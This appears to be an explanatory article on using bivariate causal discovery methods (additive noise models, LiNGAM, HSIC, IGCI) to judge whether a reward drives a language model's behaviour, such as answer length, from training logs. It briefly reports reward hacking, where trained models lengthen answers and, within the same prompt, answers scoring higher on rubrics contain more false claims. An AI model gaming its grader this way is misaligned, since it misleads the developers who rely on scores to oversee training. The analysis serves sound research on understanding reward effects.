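# Can the statistical asymmetry between cause and effect show whether a reward drives an AI system's behaviour?

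## What it means for a reward to cause behaviour, and what a log records

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by scoring its behaviour and adjusting the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. The score is called the reward. Companies and academic groups train language models this way, and they usually keep records of what the model produced and how it scored. In these records, a behaviour and a score often rise together. For example, answers may get longer as scores go up. A developer who sees this will want to know whether the reward is driving the behaviour, because changing the reward should change the behaviour if it is, but may do nothing if the two merely rise together.

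Causal discovery is the branch of statistics that tries to infer cause and effect from data. Most of its methods need many variables or an experiment, but a few need only paired observations of two variables to infer, under certain assumptions, which one is the cause. These methods are appealing for training logs because the logs already exist, whereas retraining a model to test a reward's effect is expensive. Nobody seems to have published work applying them to reward or monitoring logs, so the case for or against doing so has to rest on the methods' assumptions and on experiments with trained models.

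### The log

Suppose a developer trains a language model to answer medical questions. The model's policy is the rule, stored in its weights, that gives the probability of each output for each input. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats the prompt x as the situation and the response y as the action, and writes the policy as π(y|x). An episode is one attempt at a task. For a chatbot, this is usually one prompt and one answer, as in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Episodes are longer for an agent that works through a task step by step. A checkpoint is one saved version of the model, and a run is one complete training process.

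Each row of the developer's log records three numbers from one episode. B, the behaviour, is the length of the answer. S, the training score, is the reward a grader gave the answer, which the training algorithm then used to update the weights. M, the monitoring score, comes from a monitor, a second grader whose scores the developer records for oversight and never uses in an update. Both scores correlate with B.

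Real projects look much like this. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small open model on medical and science questions. One AI grader supplied the reward, and a panel of three stronger models graded answers for evaluation only. Answers grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters over training. When the team followed 500 prompts through eight checkpoints, the share of grading criteria that an answer satisfied correlated with its length at 0.51. They say plainly that they have not established causation. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a similar set-up, in which a training judge and a stronger judge both grade each evaluation answer every 20 training steps. (Strictly, a training judge's grades on evaluation prompts update nothing. They stand in for S because the same judge supplied the reward.)

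Length and score also correlate when a grader scores a fixed set of answers. *PIKA* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.31 over 5,000 prompts with five candidate answers each. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports rank correlations of about 0.27 and 0.37 for two reward models (models trained to score answers).

Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* lists average answer length and average reward among the metrics for a widely used training method. A developer who wants one row per episode has to save the rows separately. The difference between S and M can also be very small. The training library that Prime Intellect documents logs counts of the model's tool calls with a weight of zero. Changing the weight of one of those counts to −0.1 would make it part of the reward.

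### Cause, defined by intervention

Under the standard definition, a variable X causes Y if setting X to different values from outside the system can change the distribution of Y. The definition refers to an experiment, but no one has to run it. *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data* (Mooij, Peters and colleagues, 2014) writes do(x) for an intervention that forces X to the value x and leaves the rest of the system alone. In this notation, X causes Y if P(Y | do(x)) differs from P(Y | do(x′)) for at least one pair of values x and x′.

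Setting a variable to a value is different from selecting the log rows where it already has that value. P(S | B = 800) describes the scores of answers that happened to be 800 tokens long (a token is a word or piece of a word), while P(S | do(B = 800)) describes the scores after someone forces every answer to 800 tokens by padding or cutting it. If long answers score well only because thorough answers tend to be long, scores will be higher in the first distribution than in the second. Under the definition, any change in the distribution of Y, however slight, makes X a cause, so the size of an effect has to be measured separately.

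### Three questions inside one

"Does the reward cause the behaviour?" can refer to three different interventions:

1. Does the score respond to the behaviour? Change the length of a finished answer and grade it again.
2. Does a score shown to the model during an episode change what it does next? Change the number on display and watch the next output.
3. Did training on the score produce the behaviour? Change the scoring rule, train again, and compare the resulting models.

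In an ordinary episode, the grader scores the answer only after the model has finished writing it. The score therefore cannot have influenced that answer, and any causal arrow between the two runs from B to S. The same goes for M. The open part of question 1 is whether the grader responds to length itself or to something that tends to come with length.

In ordinary training the model never sees its score, so the answer to question 2 is no. The answer is less clear when developers paste earlier attempts and their rewards into the prompt, a technique called in-context reinforcement learning. Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Is Enough*, found that answers improved as scored attempts accumulated in the prompt, and that performance fell when they removed the rewards. Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, kept the attempts but flipped, randomised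 or deleted the scores, and the model's improvement over successive episodes hardly changed. They then held the earlier attempts fixed and tested six models. True rewards beat random rewards, flipped rewards and a prompt with no history in only 14 of 360 pairings of a task with a model. Only 147 pairings showed any benefit from the history, so 147 is the fairer denominator, but 14 is still less than a tenth of it.

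Flipping is the sharper test because it changes only the reward shown for each attempt. Kwon and colleagues detect a weak effect in their experiments, so a displayed score counts as a cause under the definition above. However, the models were small or mid-sized, and a stronger one might make more use of its scores.

Question 3 is usually the one people have in mind, and here the arrow points the other way. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the formula for the policy that this kind of training aims at:

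π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(R(x,y)/β)

Here π_ref is the reference policy, the model before reward training, R is the scoring rule, and β sets how strongly training holds the model near its starting point. Answers that R scores highly become more probable, so the scoring rule helps determine the policy. Lamparth and colleagues also intervened on the reward by training the same small model with no length penalty and with two different penalties, using four random seeds for each setting. The penalties shortened the model's answers.

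Put together, the arrows are:

- within an episode: policy → B → S, and B → M
- across updates: scoring rule → policy → B

The score in row 5,000 cannot have affected the length in row 5,000, but it can affect the length in row 6,000 through the weights. How this effect shows up in a statistical test depends on which rows the test includes. No update used M, so M cannot affect later lengths through the weights, and training on M cannot be why M correlates with B. The M column may still look just like the S column.

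Questions 1 and 3 can have different answers. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the technical report on an open model, describes answers that lengthened quickly during training, mostly in the model's reasoning text, which the grader did not receive. Training produced the length, but the score could not have responded to that text directly. Longer output after training also doesn't prove that the score caused it. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) points to a bias toward certain lengths in the loss function, the formula that turns scores into weight updates. The training prompts also affect length. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), runs that used a reward model ended with average answers between 400 and 729 tokens on one benchmark, depending on the training prompts. Before this training, the base model averaged 668.

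*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) separates questions 2 and 3 with the example of a mouse that has learned over many trials that the cheese is usually on the right. If an experimenter moves the cheese to the left for a single trial, without the mouse's knowledge, the mouse still goes right. If the experimenter moves the cheese in every trial and lets the mouse learn again, it goes left. The first intervention comes after the policy is fixed, and the second comes before. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the process of training a system adapts to a change in what actions lead to, while the frozen policy it produces generally does not.

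### Six structures behind two columns

Mooij and colleagues list six basic causal arrangements of two variables. The table applies them to B and S. Some rows describe logs that an ordinary training run would not produce, but an analyst who has only two unlabelled columns can't rule them out.

| Structure | How it could arise in a log | Does forcing B change S? | Does forcing S change B? | Are B and S dependent? |
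|---|---|---|---|---|
| B → S | The grader favours long answers | Yes | No | Yes |
| S → B | The model sees a score, then writes more or less | No | Yes | Yes |
| No causal link | The grader scores at random | No | No | No |
| Feedback | Scores shape the weights, and the weights shape later answers and their scores | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Confounder | The difficulty of the prompt affects both length and score | No | No | Yes |
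| Selection | Someone keeps only the rows with a long answer or a high score | No, before filtering | No, before filtering | Yes, in the rows kept |

If nothing links B and S, they are independent. The other five cases in the table generally produce dependence, and they can occur in combination. A correlation between B and S therefore rules out the case with no link, but it does not show which of the others, or which combination, produced it.

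Confounding is a practical concern here. When Mahmoud and colleagues pooled all their prompts, answers that satisfied more grading criteria seemed to contain no more false claims than other answers, or even fewer. This was because hard prompts both lowered grades and increased false claims. When the team compared answers to the same prompt across checkpoints, those that satisfied more criteria tended to contain more false claims.

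Mooij and colleagues illustrate selection with a mechanic who sees only cars that won't start. Flat batteries and broken starter motors are unrelated across all cars, but among the cars this mechanic sees, one with a good battery is much more likely to have a broken starter than one with a flat battery.

An analyst who knew all the interventional distributions could identify the correct row of the table. Mooij and colleagues attempt a much narrower task using only a log. They assume that the two variables are dependent and that there is no confounding, selection or feedback, then ask only which of the first two structures is the true one.

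### Why the two columns do not fix a direction

Correlation can't show the direction of causation between B and S, because it is the same in both directions. More elaborate measures of dependence can have this limitation too. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of laptops and laptop bags. People buy the bag because they own the laptop, but learning that a customer bought either one reduces the uncertainty about the other by the same amount.

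Older methods of causal discovery test for conditional independence, which means that two variables are unrelated once a third is held fixed. These tests can sometimes show the direction of causation. If two variables are independent overall but dependent among cases with the same value of a third, as with the battery and the starter, the third looks like their common effect. With only two variables, there is no third to hold fixed, so these tests can't show which one causes the other.

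The log's third column, M, probably doesn't make the approach work. If length were the only thing connecting the two graders, S and M would be independent among answers of equal length. But S ← B → M, S → B → M and M → B → S all imply exactly that pattern, so no independence test can distinguish them. In practice, both graders presumably respond to the quality of an answer as well, so S and M would stay correlated at any given length and the pattern would not appear.

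A general proof also shows that the joint distribution of two variables is not enough to determine which one causes the other. *Elements of Causal Inference* (Peters, Janzing and Schölkopf, 2017) shows that for any two real-valued variables X and Y, whatever their joint distribution, one can write Y = f(X, N) with a noise variable N independent of X. For the log, this means one can build a simulator that generates scores from lengths. For an answer of 400 tokens, it sorts the scores of all answers of that length from lowest to highest, draws a random number between 0 and 1, and returns the score that far up the list. Doing the same for every length reproduces the joint distribution in the log. A second simulator can generate lengths from scores by sorting the lengths recorded for each score and drawing from those, and it reproduces the same distribution.

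The two simulators differ only under intervention. In a made-up example, suppose both columns are rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1 and are jointly Gaussian with correlation 0.5. One simulator computes S as 0.5·B plus noise, the other computes B as 0.5·S plus noise, and the noise has variance 0.75 in both. No number of logged rows can distinguish them, but if B is forced to 2, the average score is 1 in the first simulator and 0 in the second.

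### The extra assumption, and who disputes it

A causal direction is identifiable if the observed distribution and the stated assumptions together allow only one direction. With only two variables, the distribution alone is not enough to determine the direction, so further assumptions are needed. The main assumption is that the distribution of the cause contains no information about the mechanism that turns cause into effect.

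Schölkopf and colleagues illustrate the assumption with altitude and temperature. Austria and Switzerland have their weather stations at different altitudes, but the physics that makes high places cold is much the same in both, and you can't learn about that physics from where the stations are. Altitude and temperature can still be strongly correlated, because the assumption only requires the spread of altitudes to be unrelated to the rule that converts an altitude into a temperature. The hope is that in the reverse direction, the spread of temperatures will usually be related to the rule that converts a temperature into an altitude.

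Few people dispute the impossibility result, which *Rethinking Bivariate Causal Discovery Through the Lens of Exchangeability* (2025) repeats as common ground: the causal direction between two variables cannot be identified without interventions or further assumptions. People disagree about how far to trust those assumptions. Peters and colleagues defend them but acknowledge that much remains unexplained, including why the causal direction should be the one in which a simple model fits the data, when it fits in only one. They count this among the deepest problems in the subject and offer what they call "intuitive and vague ideas" about it. *Causal Discovery via Statistical Power (CDSP)* (2026) raises a more practical concern, that the effect of violated assumptions on the traditional methods is unclear.

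The objection is more specific for AI systems. Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. Their models therefore include causal links between mechanisms, which they acknowledge breaks the usual assumption that mechanisms are independent. Reward training seems to create such a link, since it fits the policy to the scoring rule. Other researchers run experiments instead. In *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (2021), the analysts test which of two simulated agents in a corridor is leading the other by forcing one to step left and recording what the other does.

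Researchers who work from observational data often make the assumption usable by allowing only certain kinds of mechanism, such as a function of the cause plus independent noise. *Statistical Inference for Bivariate Functional Causal Discovery* (2026) argues that inferring the direction then requires checking both that the leftover noise is independent of the supposed cause and that a model of this kind fits the data.

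## Inferring direction from the noise

Suppose a grader's score is a function of an answer's length plus an error that is independent of length. The same log usually can't also be described in reverse, with length as a function of the score plus an error that is independent of the score. Additive-noise methods test both directions and infer that the one that fits is causal. They can't identify the causal direction when both fit, as in the earlier example of the two Gaussian simulators.

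### When both directions fit

The residuals show why the tie occurs. Let S = B + N, where N is the grader's error. B and N are both Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 (after rescaling), and they are independent of each other. The score then has variance 2. The straight line that best predicts length from score is B = 0.5·S, and the residual, the part of B that the line leaves unexplained, is

B − 0.5·S = 0.5·B − 0.5·N

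This residual has variance 0.5 and is uncorrelated with S, because the covariance from B cancels the covariance from N. For jointly Gaussian variables, zero correlation means independence. The reverse model, B = 0.5·S plus independent noise of variance 0.5, therefore fits exactly as well as the true one.

Mooij and colleagues give the general formula for the reverse slope. If S = α·B + N, the reverse slope is α·Var(B) / (α²·Var(B) + Var(N)), and the reverse model fits perfectly for any values of α, Var(B) and Var(N).

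### What non-Gaussian noise adds

Now let B and N each take the values −1, 0 and 1 with equal chance, still independently. The forward residual, S − B, is just N, so it is −1, 0 or 1 with equal chance at every length. The best line for predicting B from S is still B = 0.5·S, but its residual looks different:

| Score S | Probability | Possible lengths B | Backward residual B − S/2 | Variance of the residual |
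|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1/9 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 2/9 | −1, 0 | −0.5, 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 3/9 | −1, 0, 1 | −1, 0, 1 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 2/9 | 0, 1 | −0.5, 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1/9 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The residual averages 0 at every score, so its correlation with S is again zero. But its spread varies with the score, because an extreme score leaves only one possible length, while a score of 0 leaves three. If the noise were independent of the score, it would have the same distribution in every row.

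Replacing the line with a curve would not make the reverse model fit. A curve can only shift all the residuals at a given score up or down together, so it cannot turn one possible value into three. Peters, Janzing and Schölkopf (2009), in *Causal Inference on Discrete Data using Additive Noise Models*, use this argument to determine exactly when both directions fit for whole-number variables with a finite range. The possible values of the cause must split into shifted copies of a single set, with the same relative probabilities in each copy. The function must be constant on each copy, and the noise must never make the outputs from two copies overlap. Token counts and whole-number marks from a judge would meet all these conditions only by a remarkable coincidence, or if they were independent.

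*Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (Ni, 2026) traces the asymmetry in linear models generally to the Darmois–Skitovich theorem. The score and the backward residual are both weighted sums of the same two independent variables, B and N. The theorem says that two such sums can be independent only if every variable that appears in both is Gaussian. If either B or N is non-Gaussian, the backward residual must therefore depend on the score. Ni adds that a correlation test cannot detect this dependence, because least-squares residuals are always uncorrelated with the predictor.

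This is the basis of LiNGAM, the linear non-Gaussian acyclic model, which Shimizu, Hoyer and colleagues (2006) introduced in *A Linear Non-Gaussian Acyclic Model for Causal Discovery*. It makes three assumptions:

- The variables have a causal order, so that no later variable causes an earlier one.
- Each variable is a linear function of earlier ones plus noise.
- The noise terms are continuous, non-Gaussian and independent of one another.

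The third assumption rules out an unrecorded common cause, which would make the noise terms dependent. The three-valued example is not continuous, so strictly it falls outside LiNGAM, but uniform variables behave the same way. If B and N are both uniform between −1 and 1, a score of 2 determines the length exactly, while a score of 0 is consistent with any length in the range. Before LiNGAM, most work on linear models had assumed Gaussian noise, in which case the data contain no information about direction beyond the covariances.

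### Curved relationships

A grader's response to length is unlikely to be a straight line. Hoyer, Janzing and colleagues (2008), in *Nonlinear causal discovery with additive noise models*, showed that curvature can do the same job as non-Gaussian noise. In their additive noise model, or ANM,

S = f(B) + N, with N independent of B

where f can be almost any function and N can have almost any distribution. LiNGAM for two variables is the special case with a linear f and non-Gaussian noise.

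A curve helps because it makes the spread of the backward residuals change with the score, even if the lengths and the errors are both Gaussian. Suppose a grader has diminishing returns, so that going from 100 to 200 tokens raises the score a lot and going from 1,100 to 1,200 raises it very little. The grader's error has the same spread throughout. A given error in the score corresponds to a small difference in length where the curve is steep, but to hundreds of tokens where it is nearly flat. Length can therefore be estimated closely from a low score but only roughly from a high one, so the backward residuals fan out as the score rises.

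Hoyer and colleagues proved that usually only one direction fits. They assume that all the densities are positive everywhere and that the functions and densities are three times differentiable. If both directions fit, then f, the noise distribution and the distribution of the cause must together satisfy a certain differential equation. For a given f and noise distribution, apart from some degenerate cases, the log-densities of the cause that satisfy this equation lie in a three-dimensional space, whereas the space of possible log-densities is infinite-dimensional. ANMs are "generically" identifiable in the sense that if f and the two distributions were chosen without regard to one another, an exception would almost never arise. If the cause and the noise are both Gaussian, both directions fit only when f is linear.

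The grader may also distort its score after the error has entered, for example by squeezing a raw score into the range from 0 to 1 with an S-shaped curve. Zhang and Hyvärinen (2012), in *On the Identifiability of the Post-Nonlinear Causal Model*, cover this with the model

S = f₂(f₁(B) + N)

where f₂ is invertible, so that each final score corresponds to exactly one raw score. They list every situation in which both directions can fit, under smoothness conditions like those above and with noise that can take any value. For the plain ANM, where there is no outer distortion, the list is as follows:

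| Noise | Cause | Function |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | Gaussian | Linear |
| Log-mix-lin-exp | Log-mix-lin-exp | Linear |
| Log-mix-lin-exp | Exponential tail on one side, but not log-mix-lin-exp | Always rising or always falling, and flattening out at one end |
| Log-mix-lin-exp | Generalised mixture of two exponentials | Same as above |
| Generalised mixture of two exponentials | Exponential tails on both sides | Same as above |

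The logarithm of a log-mix-lin-exp density has the form c₁·exp(c₂v) + c₃v + c₄. The family includes a version of the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve often used to model the largest of many random draws. A generalised mixture of two exponentials has a density proportional to (c₁·exp(c₂v) + c₃·exp(c₄v)) raised to some power. An outer distortion doesn't change the list, but the conditions on the cause then apply to a transformed version of the cause.

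Hoyer and colleagues give an example of the second row in which the effect equals the noise minus the cause, and both the cause and the noise have Gumbel distributions. LiNGAM correctly rules out a linear reverse model, but a curved one, g(y) = log(1 + exp(−y)), fits perfectly. Whether the direction is identifiable therefore depends on which reverse models the analyst allows.

Zhang and Hyvärinen show that, under their conditions, the direction is always identifiable if f₁ is not invertible. For a reward log, the most useful case is a function that rises and then falls. Suppose a grader prefers answers of about 800 tokens and marks down shorter and longer ones. Mediocre scores then correspond to two separate groups of lengths, while top scores correspond to only one, and no additive reverse model can reproduce this pattern.

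*Generalizing Identifiability Results in Causal Discovery from Complete Data to Missing Data* (2026) describes these narrow exceptions as negligible in the mathematical sense, but a log can be close to an exception without being one. Ni points out that noise close to Gaussian may carry little information about direction in a finite sample, even when every assumption holds.

### The procedure

The standard algorithm, in the version that Mooij and colleagues set out, has five steps:

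1. Split the rows of the log into a training set and a test set.
2. On the training set, fit one curve that predicts S from B and another that predicts B from S.
3. On the test set, subtract each curve's predictions from the actual values to get two sets of residuals.
4. Measure how strongly the residuals of S depend on B, and how strongly the residuals of B depend on S.
5. Choose the direction with less dependence. If the residuals of S depend less on B, the output is B → S.

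Step 4 needs a measure that detects any kind of dependence, including a change in spread that leaves the correlation at zero. The usual choice is the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, or HSIC, which compares rows in pairs. For every pair of rows, one function (a kernel) gives the similarity of the two inputs and another gives the similarity of the two residuals. A common kernel is exp(−(u − v)²/2w²), which equals 1 when two values are the same and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by the width w. This produces two square tables of similarities with one row and one column per log entry. HSIC centres the first table, so that its rows and columns average zero, then multiplies the tables entry by entry and adds up the results:

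HSIC = (1/(n − 1)²) · Σᵢⱼ K̄ᵢⱼ·Lᵢⱼ

Here n is the number of rows, K̄ is the centred table for the inputs and L is the table for the residuals. If the inputs and residuals are independent, pairs of rows with similar inputs are no more likely than other pairs to have similar residuals, and the sum is close to zero. With a suitable kernel, the HSIC of the underlying distribution is exactly zero only if the two are independent.

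In the three-valued example, with kernels of width 1, the exact HSIC is 0 in the forward direction and about 0.0036 in the backward direction. The size of the backward value means little by itself, because it depends on the kernel width and the columns' units.

Hoyer and colleagues originally used HSIC differently. They tested each direction separately and accepted a model if the test did not reject independence, so both models could pass or both could fail. For the Old Faithful geyser, the p-value was 0.5 for the model in which an eruption's duration determines the wait until the next one, and 4.4 × 10⁻⁹ for the reverse. For German weather stations, it was 0.017 for the model in which altitude determines temperature, and 8 × 10⁻¹⁵ for the reverse. Comparing the two p-values gives the right direction for the weather stations, but at the 2% threshold the team used in its simulations, the test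 would have rejected the correct model too.

Mooij and colleagues explain part of the difficulty with thresholds. A fitted curve is never exactly right, and its errors end up in the residuals, where they can create some dependence even in the true direction. The researchers knew of no theory for calculating how much dependence to allow. They avoid the problem by assuming that exactly one direction is correct and comparing the two scores. As a result, their algorithm almost always returns a direction, even when neither model fits. *Statistical Inference for Bivariate Functional Causal Discovery* also points out that such a comparison comes with no measure of uncertainty.

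### What the consistency theorem guarantees

Under certain conditions, the probability that this algorithm names the correct direction approaches 1 as the number of rows grows. Mooij and colleagues proved this for the version that compares HSIC values directly. The conditions are:

- The rows are independent draws from a single joint distribution.
- That distribution satisfies an ANM in one direction and not in the other.
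- The regression method's average squared error, measured against the true curve on the test rows, shrinks to zero in both directions.
- The analyst fixes the kernel in advance. It must be bounded, non-negative and free of sudden jumps, and it must be able to detect every kind of dependence. The Gaussian kernel above qualifies.

The hard part of the proof was showing that the dependence created by errors in the fitted curve shrinks quickly enough not to matter. The last condition is stricter than much practice, because analysts often choose the kernel's width from the data. Mooij and colleagues knew of no consistency result for that case.

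The theorem doesn't give a sufficient number of rows. Kap, Aleksandrova and Engel (2021) studied this with simulations in *Causal Identification with Additive Noise Models*. For each test, they generated 1,000 rows from a model of the form Y = X + noise or Y = X³ + noise, using 800 for the regression and 200 for measuring dependence. They repeated each test 100 times and varied the noise from 1% to 10,000% of the cause's scale. The conditions were favourable because the regression used the right kind of function.

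The linear-Gaussian model did no better than chance, as the theory predicts. The other linear models worked only within a limited range of noise levels. When the cause and the noise were both uniform, the HSIC version reached about 90% accuracy for noise between 0.18 and 6 times the scale of the cause. When the cause was uniform and the noise Gaussian, that range narrowed to roughly 0.4 to 1.7 times (converted here to standard deviations).

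These ranges matter for reward logs because the correlation between length and score is often modest. *PIKA* reports a correlation of 0.31. In a linear model, this means that the noise has a standard deviation about three times that of length's contribution to the score. That ratio is well inside the range for uniform noise but well outside the range for Gaussian noise. A training run can produce far more than 1,000 rows, which should widen both ranges, but only if the model's other assumptions hold.

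### What a suitable reward log would look like

In the ideal case, the judge's average score depends on length in some fixed way, and its error has the same distribution at every length. Its scores may be too high or vary widely, as long as they vary just as much for an answer of 100 tokens as for one of 2,000.

Here, "error" includes any randomness in the judge and everything other than length that affects the score, such as the answer's accuracy, its tone and the difficulty of the question. Together, these must be independent of length, which rules out confounders.

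A log has some advantages. Mooij and colleagues assume no measurement error, which is rarely true of scientific data, but software can count tokens exactly. Lengths are also never exactly Gaussian, because they can't be negative. The rows should be independent and come from a single distribution, which an analyst could approximate by using one checkpoint and taking one answer to each of many separately drawn prompts. The same analysis would work for the monitoring score M if the monitor's errors met the same assumptions.

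Scores with a floor and a ceiling are harder to model this way. A judge who marks out of 10 can't overrate an answer by two points if it deserves a 9. Rubrics have the same problem. Suppose a rubric has ten criteria, and answers of a given length satisfy each one independently with the same probability. If that probability is 0.5, the share of criteria satisfied has a variance of 0.025. If it rises to 0.9 for longer answers, the variance falls to 0.009. The noise then depends on length even though the grader makes no mistakes. The post-nonlinear model can handle an S-shaped distortion at the end of an otherwise additive process, but the rubric's noise doesn't arise in that way. A reward model that outputs an unbounded number is a more promising candidate.

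A location-scale noise model also relaxes the requirement by letting the spread of the noise vary with the cause. *On the Identifiability of Causal Graphs with the Invariance Principle* (2025) describes this model and the post-nonlinear model as the most general ones identifiable from observational data alone.

Unobserved intermediate steps are also a problem. For example, length may affect the judge's impression of thoroughness, which then affects the score. *Causal Inference* (2025) points out that even if each step has additive noise, the relationship between the first variable and the last need not be an ANM. If the impression's effect on the score is nonlinear, noise in the impression shifts the score by different amounts at different lengths. The same work argues that most, if not all, causal paths contain unobserved steps like this.

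An analyst can check for some of these problems by sorting the answers into bands of length and comparing the residuals in each band. A difference in spread does not always lead to the wrong conclusion about direction. In data on abalone, a shellfish, Hoyer and colleagues found that the spread of shell length varies with age, yet their method correctly identified age as the cause (p = 0.19 for age causing length, p < 10⁻¹⁵ for the reverse).

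Within an ordinary episode, B is already known to cause S. Running the method on rows from a single checkpoint would therefore show more about whether the method suits the grader than about the grader itself. If the method returned S → B for those rows, it would be wrong.

### From a good fit to a cause

The theorems above show that if the true model is an ANM from B to S, there is usually no ANM from S to B. The method relies on the converse: if an ANM fits only from B to S, then B is the cause. No theorem establishes this. Mooij and colleagues state it as a principle, with the conclusion only "likely". They call it an "empirical assumption" because they can't calculate how likely the conclusion is.

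The argument for inferring causal direction from an additive noise model (ANM) is a form of Occam's razor. For an ANM to fit only in the wrong direction, the distribution of the true cause and the mechanism that produces the effect would have to match in a special way. The method is therefore only as reliable as the assumption that cause and mechanism are independent. For LiNGAM, Shimizu and colleagues offer tests that can reject a badly fitting model, but they write that only controlled experiments can verify a causal one.

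A made-up example shows how the bet can fail. A judge grades answers as poor (−1), fair (0) or good (1), and the answers come in five lengths, from very short (−2) to very long (2). She always grades the shortest answers poor and the longest ones good. Short answers are equally likely to get poor or fair, long ones fair or good, and medium ones any of the three. Length is the cause, because she reads each answer before she grades it.

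Now suppose the five lengths occur with probabilities 1/9, 2/9, 3/9, 2/9 and 1/9. The log is identical to the one in the three-valued example, but with the two columns swapped. Length exactly equals grade plus independent noise, and no additive model fits in the true direction, from length to grade. The algorithm would conclude that grades cause length, and more data would make this error more likely.

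That example relies on a precise set of probabilities, which is the kind of coincidence Mooij and colleagues consider unlikely. But if all five lengths are equally common, neither direction fits exactly, and with kernels of width 1 the HSIC is about 0.0039 in the true direction and 0.0026 in the false one, so the algorithm still picks the false one. Many graders presumably resemble this judge, agreeing about very bad and very good answers and varying most on those in between.

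## Inferring direction from the distribution of the cause

Additive-noise methods don't work when a grader computes the score from length by a fixed, invertible formula. Length and score then predict each other perfectly, so the residuals are zero in both directions and can't show which is the cause. Another group of methods can handle this case by checking whether one variable's distribution is related to the function that maps it to the other. The true cause's distribution should be unrelated to that function.

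### Separate choices

The assumption that the cause's distribution carries no information about the mechanism comes from the view that the two are determined separately in nature. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) add in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* that a change in the mechanism is no reason to expect the cause's distribution to change at the same time.

In a made-up example, half of a model's answers are long, and a grader approves 90% of long answers and 30% of short ones. Of the approved answers, 75% are long. The developer then switches to harder prompts, and 90% of answers are now long. The grader's approval rates for long and short answers stay the same, but the share of approved answers that are long rises to 96%. The rule for predicting length from approval changes because it depends on the mix of lengths as well as on the grader's approval rates. Schölkopf and colleagues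 expect this in general, because the distribution of the effect and the backward rule, from effect to cause, both inherit properties from the cause and the mechanism.

### Shortest descriptions

*Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition* (Janzing and Schölkopf, 2008) makes this precise by defining "information" in terms of Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity K of an object is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it and then stops. A list of a million zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, while a list of a million coin flips almost certainly has no program much shorter than the list itself.

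In these terms, if length causes score, the shortest description of the joint distribution is no shorter than separate descriptions of the cause and the mechanism:

K(P(B,S)) = K(P(B)) + K(P(S|B)), up to a constant

In the wrong direction, the two separate descriptions usually repeat some of the same information, so their total is longer. Janzing and Schölkopf give an example with two bell curves that is easy to adapt to a log. Suppose answers are either short or long, equally often. Scores for short answers follow a bell curve centred on 3, and scores for long answers follow one centred on 7, both with a standard deviation of 1. The forward description consists of the mix of lengths, followed by the two curves.

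A model that runs backwards, from score to length, starts with the distribution of scores, which has two humps. The probability that an answer with score s is long then follows an S-shaped curve, 1/(1 + exp(−4(s − 5))). This curve crosses 50% exactly halfway between the humps, and its steepness matches their width and separation. If the score came first, this match would be a coincidence. With the same scores but a curve centred on 6, the scores of short and long answers would no longer form two bell curves.

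Janzing and Schölkopf picture the cause as a source that sends values to a machine, which outputs the effect. If the descriptions of the source and the machine overlap, something other than these values must link their designs. If the descriptions overlap whichever variable is taken as the cause, Janzing and Schölkopf reject both causal directions and suspect a common cause, selection or feedback.

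No program can compute K for every object. If one could, a short program could use it to find and print the first string with a complexity above a million bits. The short program would then describe that string in far fewer than a million bits, which is a contradiction. The true distribution is also unknown, since a log is only a sample from it. *Justifying additive-noise-model based causal discovery via algorithmic information theory* (2009) uses the principle to defend additive-noise methods, but acknowledges that this makes it hard to give the principle empirical content.

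Compressing the log itself would not show which column is the cause, even with a perfect compressor. Marx and Vreeken (2021) point out in *Formally Justifying MDL-based Inference of Cause and Effect* that if you describe one column as briefly as possible, and then the other given the first, the total length is the same in either order, up to a constant. The asymmetry is in the distributions, so a description of the data alone does not capture it.

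### A version that can be computed

Information-geometric causal inference, or IGCI, replaces "no shared information" with a condition that an analyst can calculate. Daniušis, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *Inferring deterministic causal relations*, introduce it for two variables linked by an invertible function with no noise. In the simplest case, both columns run from 0 to 1 and the score is a smooth, increasing function of length, S = f(B), with f(0) = 0 and f(1) = 1. Let p(b) be the density of the lengths and f′(b) the slope of the function, which is how fast the score rises at length b. The condition is

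∫ log f′(b) · p(b) db = ∫ log f′(b) db

with both integrals from 0 to 1 and natural logarithms. The left side averages the log slope over the answers in the log, and the right side averages it over all lengths equally. The two are the same if log slope and density are uncorrelated, which means that answers are no more common where the score rises steeply than where it is nearly flat.

IGCI uses the left side as its score, C. The average slope of f is 1, since f climbs from 0 to 1 over a distance of 1. The average of a logarithm is never greater than the logarithm of the average, so the right side is at most log 1 = 0. If the condition holds, C is therefore negative, unless f is a straight line, in which case C is 0 and the method gives no answer. The same formula gives exactly −C in the backward direction, so the rule is to infer B → S if C is negative and S → B if C is positive.

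C also equals H(S) − H(B), where H is the differential entropy, −∫ p log p. On the range from 0 to 1, H is 0 for a uniform distribution and negative for any other. The rule is therefore to treat the more evenly spread variable as the cause. Mooij and colleagues explain this by saying that a function usually adds its own irregularities to those of its input and seldom smooths them out.

### A worked example

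Suppose the score is the square of the rescaled length, S = B², and lengths are uniform between 0 and 1.

| | B → S | S → B |
|---|---|---|
| Function | S = B² | B = √S |
| Slope | 2b | 1/(2√s) |
| Density of the supposed cause | 1 | 1/(2√s) |
| Average log slope, all values weighted equally | −0.307 | −0.193 |
| Average log slope, weighted by density | −0.307 | +0.307 |

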